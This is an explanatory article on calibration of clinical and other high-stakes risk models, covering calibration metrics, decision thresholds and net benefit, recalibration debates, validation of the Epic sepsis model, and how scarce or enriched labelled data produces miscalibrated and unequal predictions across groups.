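# Calibrated Uncertainty in Healthcare and Other High-Stakes Decisions: How Scarce Labels and Biased Data Make Confident Predictions Unfair

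## Calibration and learning from few labels

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes information about a patient, such as age, scan measurements and blood tests, and returns the probability that the patient has or will develop a disease. Some are short regression formulas, and others are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes until the output fits a set of examples. Researchers build these models from data on past patients whose true condition was recorded, and doctors use them to help decide who needs another test, a drug or an operation.

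A woman with an ovarian tumour is waiting for surgery, and her surgeon has to choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. A model called ADNEX puts the probability that her tumour is malignant at 10%. Her outcome alone can't show whether the 10% is right, because her tumour is either malignant or it isn't. But if ADNEX gives 10% to a thousand women, about a hundred of them should turn out to have malignant tumours. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly to mean that, of every 100 patients given a risk of x%, close to x will have the "event", the field's term for the outcome a model predicts.

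Machine-learning researchers more often talk about confidence, the probability a model assigns to its most likely answer. For this woman that answer is "benign", and the confidence is 90%. The same idea of calibration applies to confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

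### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

In this field, discrimination means how well a model ranks patients who have the disease above patients who don't, and has nothing to do with unfair treatment. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly picked patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly picked patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not their size.

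An example with six invented patients shows an awkward consequence of that last point. Model B's risks are model A's divided by 20.

| Patient | Heart attack? | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 4.5% |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 4.0% |
| 3 | Yes | 70% | 3.5% |
| 4 | No | 30% | 1.5% |
| 5 | No | 20% | 1.0% |
| 6 | No | 10% | 0.5% |

Both models give every patient who had a heart attack a higher risk than every patient who didn't, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1. But model A's risks add up to 3 expected heart attacks, which is how many there were, while model B's add up to 0.15. With only six patients, we can tell that model A is right on average, but not whether it is right at each level of risk. Swaminathan and colleagues warn about the same 20-fold error, with which a patient whose real risk is 40% would be told 2% and go without preventive treatment.

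Real models show milder versions of this. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested the ADNEX model on 894 women whose diagnoses were already known, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. ADNEX had a high AUROC of 0.91, but its predicted risks added up to only about 350 malignant tumours, so the actual number was 23% higher. A model can also fail in the opposite way. If it gave each of these women a risk of 49%, the share with a malignant tumour, it would be calibrated but wouldn't help a surgeon identify which women were more likely to have one.

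Doctors need predictions with both good calibration and good discrimination. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) reports that systematic reviews found that studies assess calibration far less often than discrimination. Later guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists a calibration plot and the AUROC among the results that every study should report.

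### Measuring calibration

A calibration plot, or reliability diagram, is the simplest check. An analyst sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability. For each bin, the horizontal axis shows the average prediction and the vertical axis shows how often the predicted outcome occurred. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal where the predicted probabilities were too high and above it where they were too low. The ADNEX curve lay above the diagonal almost everywhere.

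To boil the picture down to one number, researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size. Guo and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* is the number of bins and |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in bin *m*. The two terms on the right are the share of that bin's predictions that were correct and their average confidence. Suppose a model classifies 200 scans as showing disease or not. Its confidence in the answer it picks is never below 0.5 because there are only two options, so if the bins are 0.2 wide, only the top three can contain predictions.

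| Confidence | Scans | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 42 − 6 = 36 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | 90 − 14 = 76 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The subtractions show how many fewer correct answers each bin has than its confidence implied. The first bin holds a fifth of the scans and adds nothing to the ECE. The second adds 60/200 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the third adds 100/200 × 0.14 = 0.07. The ECE is therefore 0.10, meaning that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. The gap is largest in the bin where the model is most confident.

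The ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and when each bin has few patients, chance alone produces gaps. It also doesn't show the direction of the error, because the formula takes absolute values.

Measuring calibration by confidence instead of risk can hide a subtler problem in medicine. Imagine two equally large groups of patients, one given a 10% risk of disease and the other a 90% risk. The model is 90% confident in its prediction for every patient ("healthy" for the first group, "ill" for the second), so they all go in the same bin. Now suppose that 20% of the first group and 100% of the second are ill. The model is right about 80% of the first group and 100% of the second. Its average accuracy is therefore 90%, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero. Yet the predicted risk was ten points too low for both groups. Medical statisticians avoid this problem by plotting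 the predicted risk of the event itself, so it is worth checking whether a paper uses confidence or risk.

Other common measures include the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. The intercept shows whether predicted risks are off on average. Its target is 0, and a positive value means that the risks are too low, while a negative value means that they are too high. The slope shows whether the risks are spread out properly. Its target is 1, and a value below 1 means that they are too extreme, or too near 0% and 100%. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on risk models for surgical patients, gives the example of a model that predicts a near-100% risk for patients of whom 75% have the event, and a near-0% risk for patients of whom 25% do. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93 among the 894 women, so its risks were too low on average but spread about right.

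The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and the score reflects both discrimination and calibration. For the six heart patients above, it is about 0.05 for model A and 0.46 for model B, even though the two models have the same AUROC.

### Counting errors at a threshold

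Surgeons eventually have to turn a probability into a decision. If they choose the more extensive operation whenever ADNEX gives a risk of 10% or more, as is commonly recommended, the 894 women fall into four cells.

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 10% or more | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Risk below 10% | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
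| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The true positive rate is the share of malignant tumours that the model flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of benign tumours that it flags, 164 of 460, or 36%. Both rates are for groups defined by the diagnosis, which nobody has yet when the surgeon is deciding. The positive predictive value is instead the share of flagged women who had a malignant tumour, 414 of 578, or 72%.

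The positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the disease is among the patients. Almost half of these women had a malignant tumour. If the true and false positive rates stayed the same in a clinic where only 5% did, the positive predictive value would fall to about 12%, because most of the flagged women would have benign tumours. Two groups of patients with different disease rates can therefore have the same true and false positive rates, yet a flagged patient in one group can be much more likely to have the disease than a flagged patient in the other.

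### Why labels are scarce

None of these figures can be calculated until somebody finds out which tumours were malignant. The recorded true answer for a case is its label, and the cases with labels form the labelled set. Hospitals hold enormous numbers of scans and records, but far fewer labels.

Expert time is the obvious bottleneck in labelling. The annotation standards for one collection of abdominal scans in *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) require a trained radiologist to spend about 30 to 60 minutes on each organ in each three-dimensional CT scan. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that tracing a complicated tumour, such as one in the pancreas, can take more than an hour. Experts also disagree, so careful projects have several of them label the same image.

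Some labels are getting much cheaper. In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists turn 2,923 written CT reports into structured labels, which took about 33 hours and cost about €1,230. Large language models did it for €2.60 on average, but got every field right in only 85% of reports, compared with 95% for the radiologists. A simple rule-based program that passed only its failures to a language model reached 98.5% for about €0.40. That figure is probably too high, because the reference answers kept every field that the rule-based program had filled in without an error flag. More importantly, these savings apply only to information that a radiologist has already written down, and not to, say, the outline of a tumour that no one has traced.

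Fewer labels may also be enough, depending on the case. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High performance with fewer labels using semi-weakly supervised learning*, trained models to find pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Every scan had an overall label, but only some of the image slices did. With labels on 27.5% of slices, the AUROC was 0.928, against 0.932 with labels on all of them. For large central clots, which are easier to find, labels on 2.5% of slices were enough to reach 0.972. For small clots at the edges of the lungs, the same 2.5% gave only 0.829, and it took 27.5% to reach 0.912. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, so these results don't show whether its probabilities were accurate.

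Other labels cost little to record but take years to arrive. A model of ten-year cardiovascular risk needs patients who have been followed for ten years, by which time treatments and habits may have changed. The labels that eventually arrive can still be inaccurate. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares blood measurements taken when patients enrolled with the diagnoses that doctors recorded over the next five years. The later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for the measurements for diabetes, but a poor one for anaemia. In identifying patients whose blood had shown anaemia at enrolment, a model trained on the diagnoses had an AUROC 0.08 lower than one trained on the measurements.

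Semi-supervised learning is meant to compensate for the shortage of labels by training a model on a small labelled set together with a large unlabelled one. In a common version, the model first learns from the labelled cases and then makes predictions for the unlabelled ones. Some or all of those predictions become pseudo-labels, which are treated as true answers in further training. Many methods accept a pseudo-label only when the model's confidence is high. This approach is attractive for a hospital with a million scans and a few hundred expert labels. However, if confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, wrong predictions pass the filter and the model trains on them.

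Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) discuss fairness in a short societal impact statement in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*. They write that better calibration is highly important for uses such as healthcare because a calibrated model can better quantify its own uncertainty. They also warn that bias can enter during data collection or training and could lead to unfair and unjust predictions. They think this problem might be more acute in semi-supervised learning, where the small share of labelled cases "may highly misrepresent the ground truth data".

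Calibration is hard to combine with learning from few labels, because checking calibration also takes labels. If the labelled patients don't represent everyone, a model can pass the check on them and still give wrong probabilities for other patients. Loh and colleagues raised this concern as an argument rather than a finding, since their experiments used standard image collections and simulated crystals and tested no demographic groups.

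## Why treatment decisions need correct probabilities

In the ADNEX example, surgeons choose the more extensive operation for every woman with a predicted risk of 10% or more. That cut-off is a decision threshold, the predicted risk at which doctors act. It reflects a judgement about how much the operation helps a woman with cancer compared with how much it harms a woman without. Even a sensible threshold can lead to the wrong treatment if the probabilities are wrong. If a model predicts a 6% risk for women whose risk is really 15%, they won't get the more extensive operation, even though their real risk is above the threshold.

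### Where the threshold comes from

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the standard way to set a threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* describes. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the doctor either treats or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a sick person, meaning the utility with treatment minus the utility without it. Let *H* be the harm of treating a healthy person, the amount of utility that the treatment costs them. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment brings an average benefit of *pB* and an average harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worth giving when

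$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the same threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). This form makes it clearer that the threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so a doctor doesn't have to put an absolute value on either.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* illustrates the formula with a preventive drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. Suppose the side effect is as bad as a heart attack. Among 100 people who would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents 10 heart attacks and causes one side effect, a net gain of 9. Among 100 people who would have stayed well, it causes one side effect and prevents no heart attacks. So *B* is 9, *H* is 1 and the threshold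 is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A more effective drug has a lower threshold. If it halved the risk, *B* would be 49 and the threshold would be 2%.

If a group of patients has a true risk of 15% but a model gives them 6%, doctors who follow the model won't prescribe the drug. Of every 100 such patients, 15 would have gained 9 units each and 85 would have lost 1 unit each, so the group misses out on 15 × 9 − 85 × 1 = 50 units of benefit. A unit here is a hundredth of a heart attack, so the loss is equivalent to one avoidable heart attack for every 200 patients. If the model makes the opposite mistake, giving 15% when the true risk is 6%, doctors prescribe the drug and every 100 patients lose 94 × 1 − 6 × 9 = 40 units.

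Some errors don't affect the decision. Patients with a true risk of 40% get the drug whether the model gives them 40% or 25%. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that errors matter most for risks close to the threshold. But the threshold isn't the same for everyone. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another man might want the biopsy at 5%. Thresholds vary even more between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is fairly unlikely, but want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before giving chemotherapy. A model that serves many patients therefore needs to be right over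 a range of risks.

The same calculation applies to lending and bail. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the medical threshold from a profit *P* and a loss *L*, as *L*/(*L* + *P*), which also works for a lender. Suppose a lender earns €1,000 when a borrower repays and loses €5,000 when a borrower defaults. Lending is profitable on average if the probability of repayment is above 5,000/6,000, or 83%, so the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 17%. If a group of applicants has a true default risk of 10% but a model predicts 20%, the lender turns them away. For every 100 of them, the lender gives up 90 × €1,000 − 10 × €5,000 = €40,000, and 90 people who would have repaid don't get a loan. For a judge deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial, *H* is the harm of jailing someone who would have come back to court, and *B* is the benefit of detaining someone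 who wouldn't have. The formula is the same, but people disagree much more about the values of *H* and *B*, and the defendant bears the harm while others get most of the benefit.

### Net benefit

Net benefit applies this reasoning to a whole group of patients. It is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, per patient:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

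Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the decision threshold. The weight *t*/(1 − *t*) equals *H*/*B*, so at a threshold of 10% a false positive counts a ninth as much as a true positive. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

With the 10% threshold, ADNEX had 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women, so its net benefit was (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.443. Choosing the extensive operation for everyone would have given 434 true positives, 460 false positives and a net benefit of 0.428. The difference looks small because almost half of these women had cancer, which makes the extensive operation for everyone a fairly good policy. Using the model would spare 296 women with benign tumours the bigger operation but would miss 20 cancers. At this threshold, one missed cancer counts as much as nine spared operations.

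Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve. This helps when the older measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* cites a comparison of two models for predicting the result of a prostate biopsy. One had a better AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from those two facts which model to use, but can compare the models' net benefit on a single scale.

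A model can do worse than no model at all, and Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows exactly when. Call the share of patients at or above the threshold *s*, and the share of those patients who turn out to have the disease *Y*. The formula for net benefit then becomes

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{s}{1-t}\,(Y-t)$$

This is positive only if *Y* is greater than *t*. So a model beats treating nobody when the disease rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold. By a similar argument, it beats treating everybody when the disease rate among the patients it doesn't flag is below the threshold. ADNEX passes both tests at a 10% threshold, since 72% of the flagged women and 6% of the others had a malignant tumour.

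Overestimating risk can violate the first condition by flagging people who don't need treatment, which lowers the share of the flagged group who do, and underestimating risk can violate the second by leaving people who need treatment unflagged. Two hypothetical clinics with 1,000 patients each show both problems at a threshold of 10%. In the low-risk clinic, half of the patients have a true risk of 2% and half have 8%, and the model doubles every risk. In the high-risk clinic, the true risks are 12% and 40%, and the model halves them.

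| | Net benefit of the model | Treating nobody | Treating everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic, risks doubled | −0.011 | 0 | −0.056 |
| High-risk clinic, risks halved | 0.167 | 0 | 0.178 |

In the low-risk clinic, nobody's true risk reaches 10%, but the model predicts a 16% risk for half of the patients, and their doctors treat them. In the high-risk clinic, everyone should get treatment, but the model there predicts a 6% risk for half of the patients. Both models rank their patients correctly by risk.

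Hoessly adds that a good model can do worse than either policy by chance in a small sample. A calibrated model should on average do at least as well as both policies over all patients, though not necessarily within every subgroup. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues count miscalibration as harmful even in a model that beats both policies, if correcting its probabilities would substantially raise its net benefit.

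### A model with no net benefit until recalibration

Hyponatremia, a low level of sodium in the blood, makes older people more likely to fall and often goes unnoticed. Lee and Jun (2026), in *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk*, used South Korean insurance records to predict who would be diagnosed with or treated for it within a few months. The condition is rare in such records, so they trained their models on 962 people who had it and 3,848 people of similar age and sex who didn't. This common method gives a model enough positive cases to learn from, but it meant a fifth of the people in the development data had hyponatremia.

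Lee and Jun then tested the models on 648,586 people from a later year, of whom only 0.11% had the condition. The best model had an AUROC of 0.746, about the same as before. But its average predicted risk was 16%, roughly 150 times too high, and it had no net benefit at any threshold. Lee and Jun then recalibrated the model, which means they adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies. They shifted every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The shift didn't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stayed at 0.746, but the model now had a higher net benefit than either treating everybody or treating nobody at thresholds of about 0.1% to 0.2%.

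Even then, the gain was modest. At a threshold of 0.2%, the net benefit was equivalent to finding about two extra cases per 10,000 people without any false positives, in a population with about eleven cases per 10,000. That threshold suits only a step as cheap as a blood test, since it implies that finding one case is worth 499 unnecessary checks. From about 0.5% upwards, using the model was no better than treating nobody. Recalibration can't improve how well a model distinguishes higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, even when it corrects the probabilities.

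The same thing happened with Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can cause bulges (aneurysms) in the arteries of the heart. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* oversampled the rare aneurysm cases, so they made up a larger share of the training data than they do in reality. The actual number of aneurysms was 5.4% of the number the model predicted. After a single shift like Lee and Jun's, the two numbers matched, and the model had a positive net benefit at thresholds from 1% to 28%. The confidence interval for the ratio of actual to predicted cases still ran from 0.5 to 2, so the true risks could be anywhere from half to double what the recalibrated model gives.

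### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which supplies many American hospitals with electronic records, released a model in 2018 that gives every patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In the best-known test of that first version, in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At a cut-off score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time. Its calibration was poor, and its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76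 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Part of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Epic responded, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher cut-off would suit attending doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. But a higher cut-off can't reduce missed cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at a cut-off of 6.

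The timing of predictions was another problem. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay counted. The study's baseline AUROC was 0.62, and it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for predictions made before treatment began. The model's first version had antibiotic orders among its inputs, so some of its apparent skill probably came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. In a statement to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic pointed out that the pooled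 studies had mostly tested its first-generation models.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version was clearly better at ranking patients, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the cut-off at each site was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get very different rates of missed cases and false alarms.

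The scores still aren't probabilities. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained second version in 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, without showing the scores to doctors. Under the definition of sepsis that the model was trained on, the AUROC was 0.89. It didn't drop when they left out predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactate test, another sign that they suspect sepsis. A score of 60 didn't mean a 60% risk, and even at the highest scores no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. The average calibration error was 0.05, which is large given that only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. The model had a net benefit only at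 low thresholds, which give false alarms little weight.

Results also depend on whether researchers score each hospital stay or each prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for a second version of the model without local training. When they scored each stay by its peak prediction, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method gives better results partly because it ignores early false alarms in patients who develop sepsis days later, even though nurses have to respond to those alarms too.

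The model may still help patients. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* examined 14,254 hospital visits after one health system made Epic's scores visible to doctors, and compared the outcomes with those predicted from earlier data. The in-hospital death rate was 1.21% instead of the expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was also lower than expected. But this wasn't a randomised trial, so the four months with the model may have differed from the earlier period in other ways.

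### When ranking is enough

Some decisions seem to need only a ranking of patients by risk, not correct probabilities. If a hospital offers 50 places in a follow-up programme to the 50 patients with the highest predicted risks, dividing every prediction by 20 doesn't change who gets a place. Hoessly's formula supports this, because when two models flag the same number of patients, the one with more true positives has the higher net benefit at every threshold. The hospital can therefore choose between the models without knowing the threshold or the exact risks.

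This works as long as the model is wrong in the same way for everyone. For example, the 50 places could go to either 50 men with a true risk of 20% or 50 women with a true risk of 30%. If the model estimates the men's risk correctly but puts the women's at 15%, the men get all the places. The programme then reaches 10 people who would have become ill instead of 15, and it excludes the group that needed it more. The same can happen when a hospital merges lists from two models that each rank their own patients well but overestimate or underestimate risk by different amounts.

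A ranking also doesn't show how many patients should be treated. If there are 50 places but only 30 patients have a risk high enough to justify the treatment, filling the other 20 places does more harm than good. Nor can a health service use a ranking alone to decide whether to pay for 50 places or 200. Ranking is therefore enough when the number of places is fixed, all of them are worth filling, and the order is right across groups.

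### Recalibrating without asking why

Wrong probabilities do a lot of harm, but Swaminathan and colleagues argue that people should ask why a model's probabilities are off before adjusting the model mathematically.

In one example, researchers at Hospital A build a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B tests the model, finds that it is miscalibrated, and recalibrates it to its own patients. The model is miscalibrated because pathologists at the two hospitals assess tumours differently. If Hospital B were about to adopt Hospital A's method of assessing tumours, the original model would be better than the recalibrated one, even at Hospital B.

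Suppose, for example, that 30% of tumours graded "high" at Hospital A come back, but only 15% at Hospital B, where pathologists also give that grade to milder tumours. Recalibrating the model for Hospital B lowers the predicted risk for a high-grade tumour to 15%, which is correct for now. If Hospital B later starts grading as Hospital A does, its high-grade patients will have a 30% risk, but the model will still predict 15%. If doctors offer further treatment only when the predicted risk is above 20%, these patients will miss out on it because of the recalibration.

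Real models have had similar problems. One that predicts prostate cancer was developed in a research trial that recorded any family history, however mild. In ordinary practice, doctors tend to write down only striking cases, such as a father with aggressive cancer at a young age, so a family history in their records is a stronger warning sign. Shifting every man's risk by the same amount might fix the average, but the model would still give family history too little weight.

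Swaminathan and colleagues also criticise how researchers have adapted the Framingham model of heart disease, which was developed mostly on white people. The model overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. Researchers recalibrated it for these groups without discussing why it was wrong. Shifting the predicted risks for one ethnic group amounts to adding race to the model, which Swaminathan and colleagues say needs a strong causal justification. The errors may come from differences in diet, treatment or record-keeping, which can change over time and vary a lot within a group.

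Swaminathan and colleagues don't oppose recalibration as such, since it can correct for a known cause. Lee and Jun knew that the training data for their hyponatremia model contained far too many cases, so they shifted its predictions to account for that. The decision is harder when nobody knows the cause. Mishra and colleagues recommend considering recalibration whenever there is evidence that it could make a model meaningfully more useful in the clinic, and doctors may keep using the wrong probabilities while they wait for an explanation. Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may not have the expertise and data to investigate, but they think even a partial explanation is better than none.

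Wong and colleagues want every health system that uses the Epic model to check it on its own patients. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and consider a separate study of a sepsis model at each of them too slow and expensive. A unit that small might need years to see enough sepsis cases to tell whether a model's errors come from poor calibration or chance. But if researchers elsewhere have found what causes the model's errors, such as a different way of recording infections, the unit can at least check whether that applies to its own patients.

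## How a small labelled set misrepresents the population

A model can give wrong probabilities even when every label is correct, because the patients with labels may differ from the patients the model will serve. Sometimes they differ by chance, and sometimes because researchers deliberately collected extra positive cases or doctors decided who got the test that produces the label. Collecting more labels in the same way reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of these choices.

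### Chance in small groups

Suppose a hospital picks 200 patients at random for an expert to label, and 20 of them belong to a minority group in which 5% of people have the disease. On average, one of the 20 should have it, but the chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A model that can identify members of the group may then learn to predict that none of them has the disease. There is also a 26% chance that two or more of the 20 have it, which would make the disease look at least twice as common in the group as it is. If 5% of the rest of the population also has the disease, the chance that none of the other 180 patients has it is about 1 in 10,000.

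The hospital would struggle to notice the mistake from these labels. Finding no cases among 20 people is compatible with any prevalence up to about 14%. With only one positive case, the model's measured true positive rate for the group can only be 0% or 100%. To have a 95% chance of at least one positive case, the hospital needs labels for 59 members of the group. That takes about 590 labels if it keeps picking patients at random, but only 59 if it samples the group directly.

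Small samples are only one reason why a model may make more errors for one group than for another. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error rate into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. Variance is the error that arises because the predictions change from sample to sample. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that arises because even the typical prediction differs from the best one possible with the recorded features. Noise is the error that the best possible prediction would still make, because the features don't fully determine the outcome. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

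$$\text{Gap} = \bigl|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\bigr|$$

where *N*, *B* and *V* are each group's noise, bias and variance.

Suppose a model misclassifies 12% of men (8 points from noise, 1 from bias and 3 from variance) and 20% of women (10 from noise, 2 from bias and 8 from variance). Variance accounts for 5 points of the 8-point gap, and labels for more women could shrink that part. A more flexible model might remove the 1 point from bias. The 2 points from noise will remain until someone measures something new about the patients, such as another blood marker. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise the expected error rates only by using new information or by adding bias or variance. In practice, adding bias or variance can mean making predictions worse for the group that had the better ones.

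Chen and colleagues used US census data to train a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%, but they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. This may be because the recorded features explain less about female managers' pay, in which case more detailed job categories would help more than data on more people.

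The hospital example used notes on 25,879 intensive care patients to predict who would die. Error rates for Black and Hispanic patients were very different, even though about 10% to 11% of each group died. White patients made up 71% of the data but didn't have the lowest error rate, so the group with the most data doesn't always get the best predictions. Some gaps narrowed as the training set grew. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests where to look for missing features. However, splitting error into bias, variance and noise is difficult when a model has many inputs, because bias and noise are then hard to estimate. The method also assumes that new labels come from the same population as the patients the model will serve.

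### Too many positive cases

Lee and Jun trained their hyponatremia model on an enriched labelled set, meaning one with a larger share of positive cases than the population, and later shifted its predictions on the log-odds scale to correct for that. The size of the shift follows from Bayes' rule. If *x* stands for a patient's recorded features, the odds of disease are

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x)}{P(\text{well}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{ill})}{P(x\mid \text{well})} \times \frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{well})}$$

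The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, or how much more common these features are among ill people than among well people. If researchers sample at random within each group, enrichment leaves this ratio the same and changes only the second factor, the odds of disease before anyone looks at the features. Statisticians call this change prior shift. To correct for it, we divide the model's odds by the odds of disease in the labelled set and multiply by the odds in the population.

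Suppose half of the labelled patients are ill, but only 5% of the population is. The odds of illness are therefore 1 for the labelled set and 5/95, or 1/19, for the population. A model trained on the labelled set estimates a patient's risk at 80%, which is odds of 4. Correcting for the population's lower rate of illness multiplies those odds by 1/19, which gives odds of 4/19 and a risk of 4/(4 + 19), or about 17%.

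| Risk given by the model | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

A doctor who treats at a 10% risk should therefore wait until this model gives 68%.

Unequal enrichment makes the same predicted risk correspond to different true risks in different groups. Suppose the disease affects 5% of both men and women. Researchers label equal numbers of each, and half of the labelled men are ill but only a fifth of the labelled women, perhaps because the archive they searched came from a clinic that mostly treated men. A model that uses sex as an input gives a man and a woman an 80% risk each. The man's true risk is 17%, as before. The odds among labelled women were 1/4, so the woman's likelihood ratio must be 16 to reach 80%, and her true risk is 16/(16 + 19), or 46%.

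An analyst who ignores sex would apply one shift to everybody, based on the 35% of all labelled patients who were ill. Both patients would then get an estimated risk of 28%, which is too high for the man and too low for the woman. If the threshold for treatment is 30%, the woman won't be treated. The analyst needs a separate shift for each group, which requires knowing each group's true prevalence. Leaving sex out of the model solves the problem only if the other inputs don't reveal it, and many blood tests and body measurements do.

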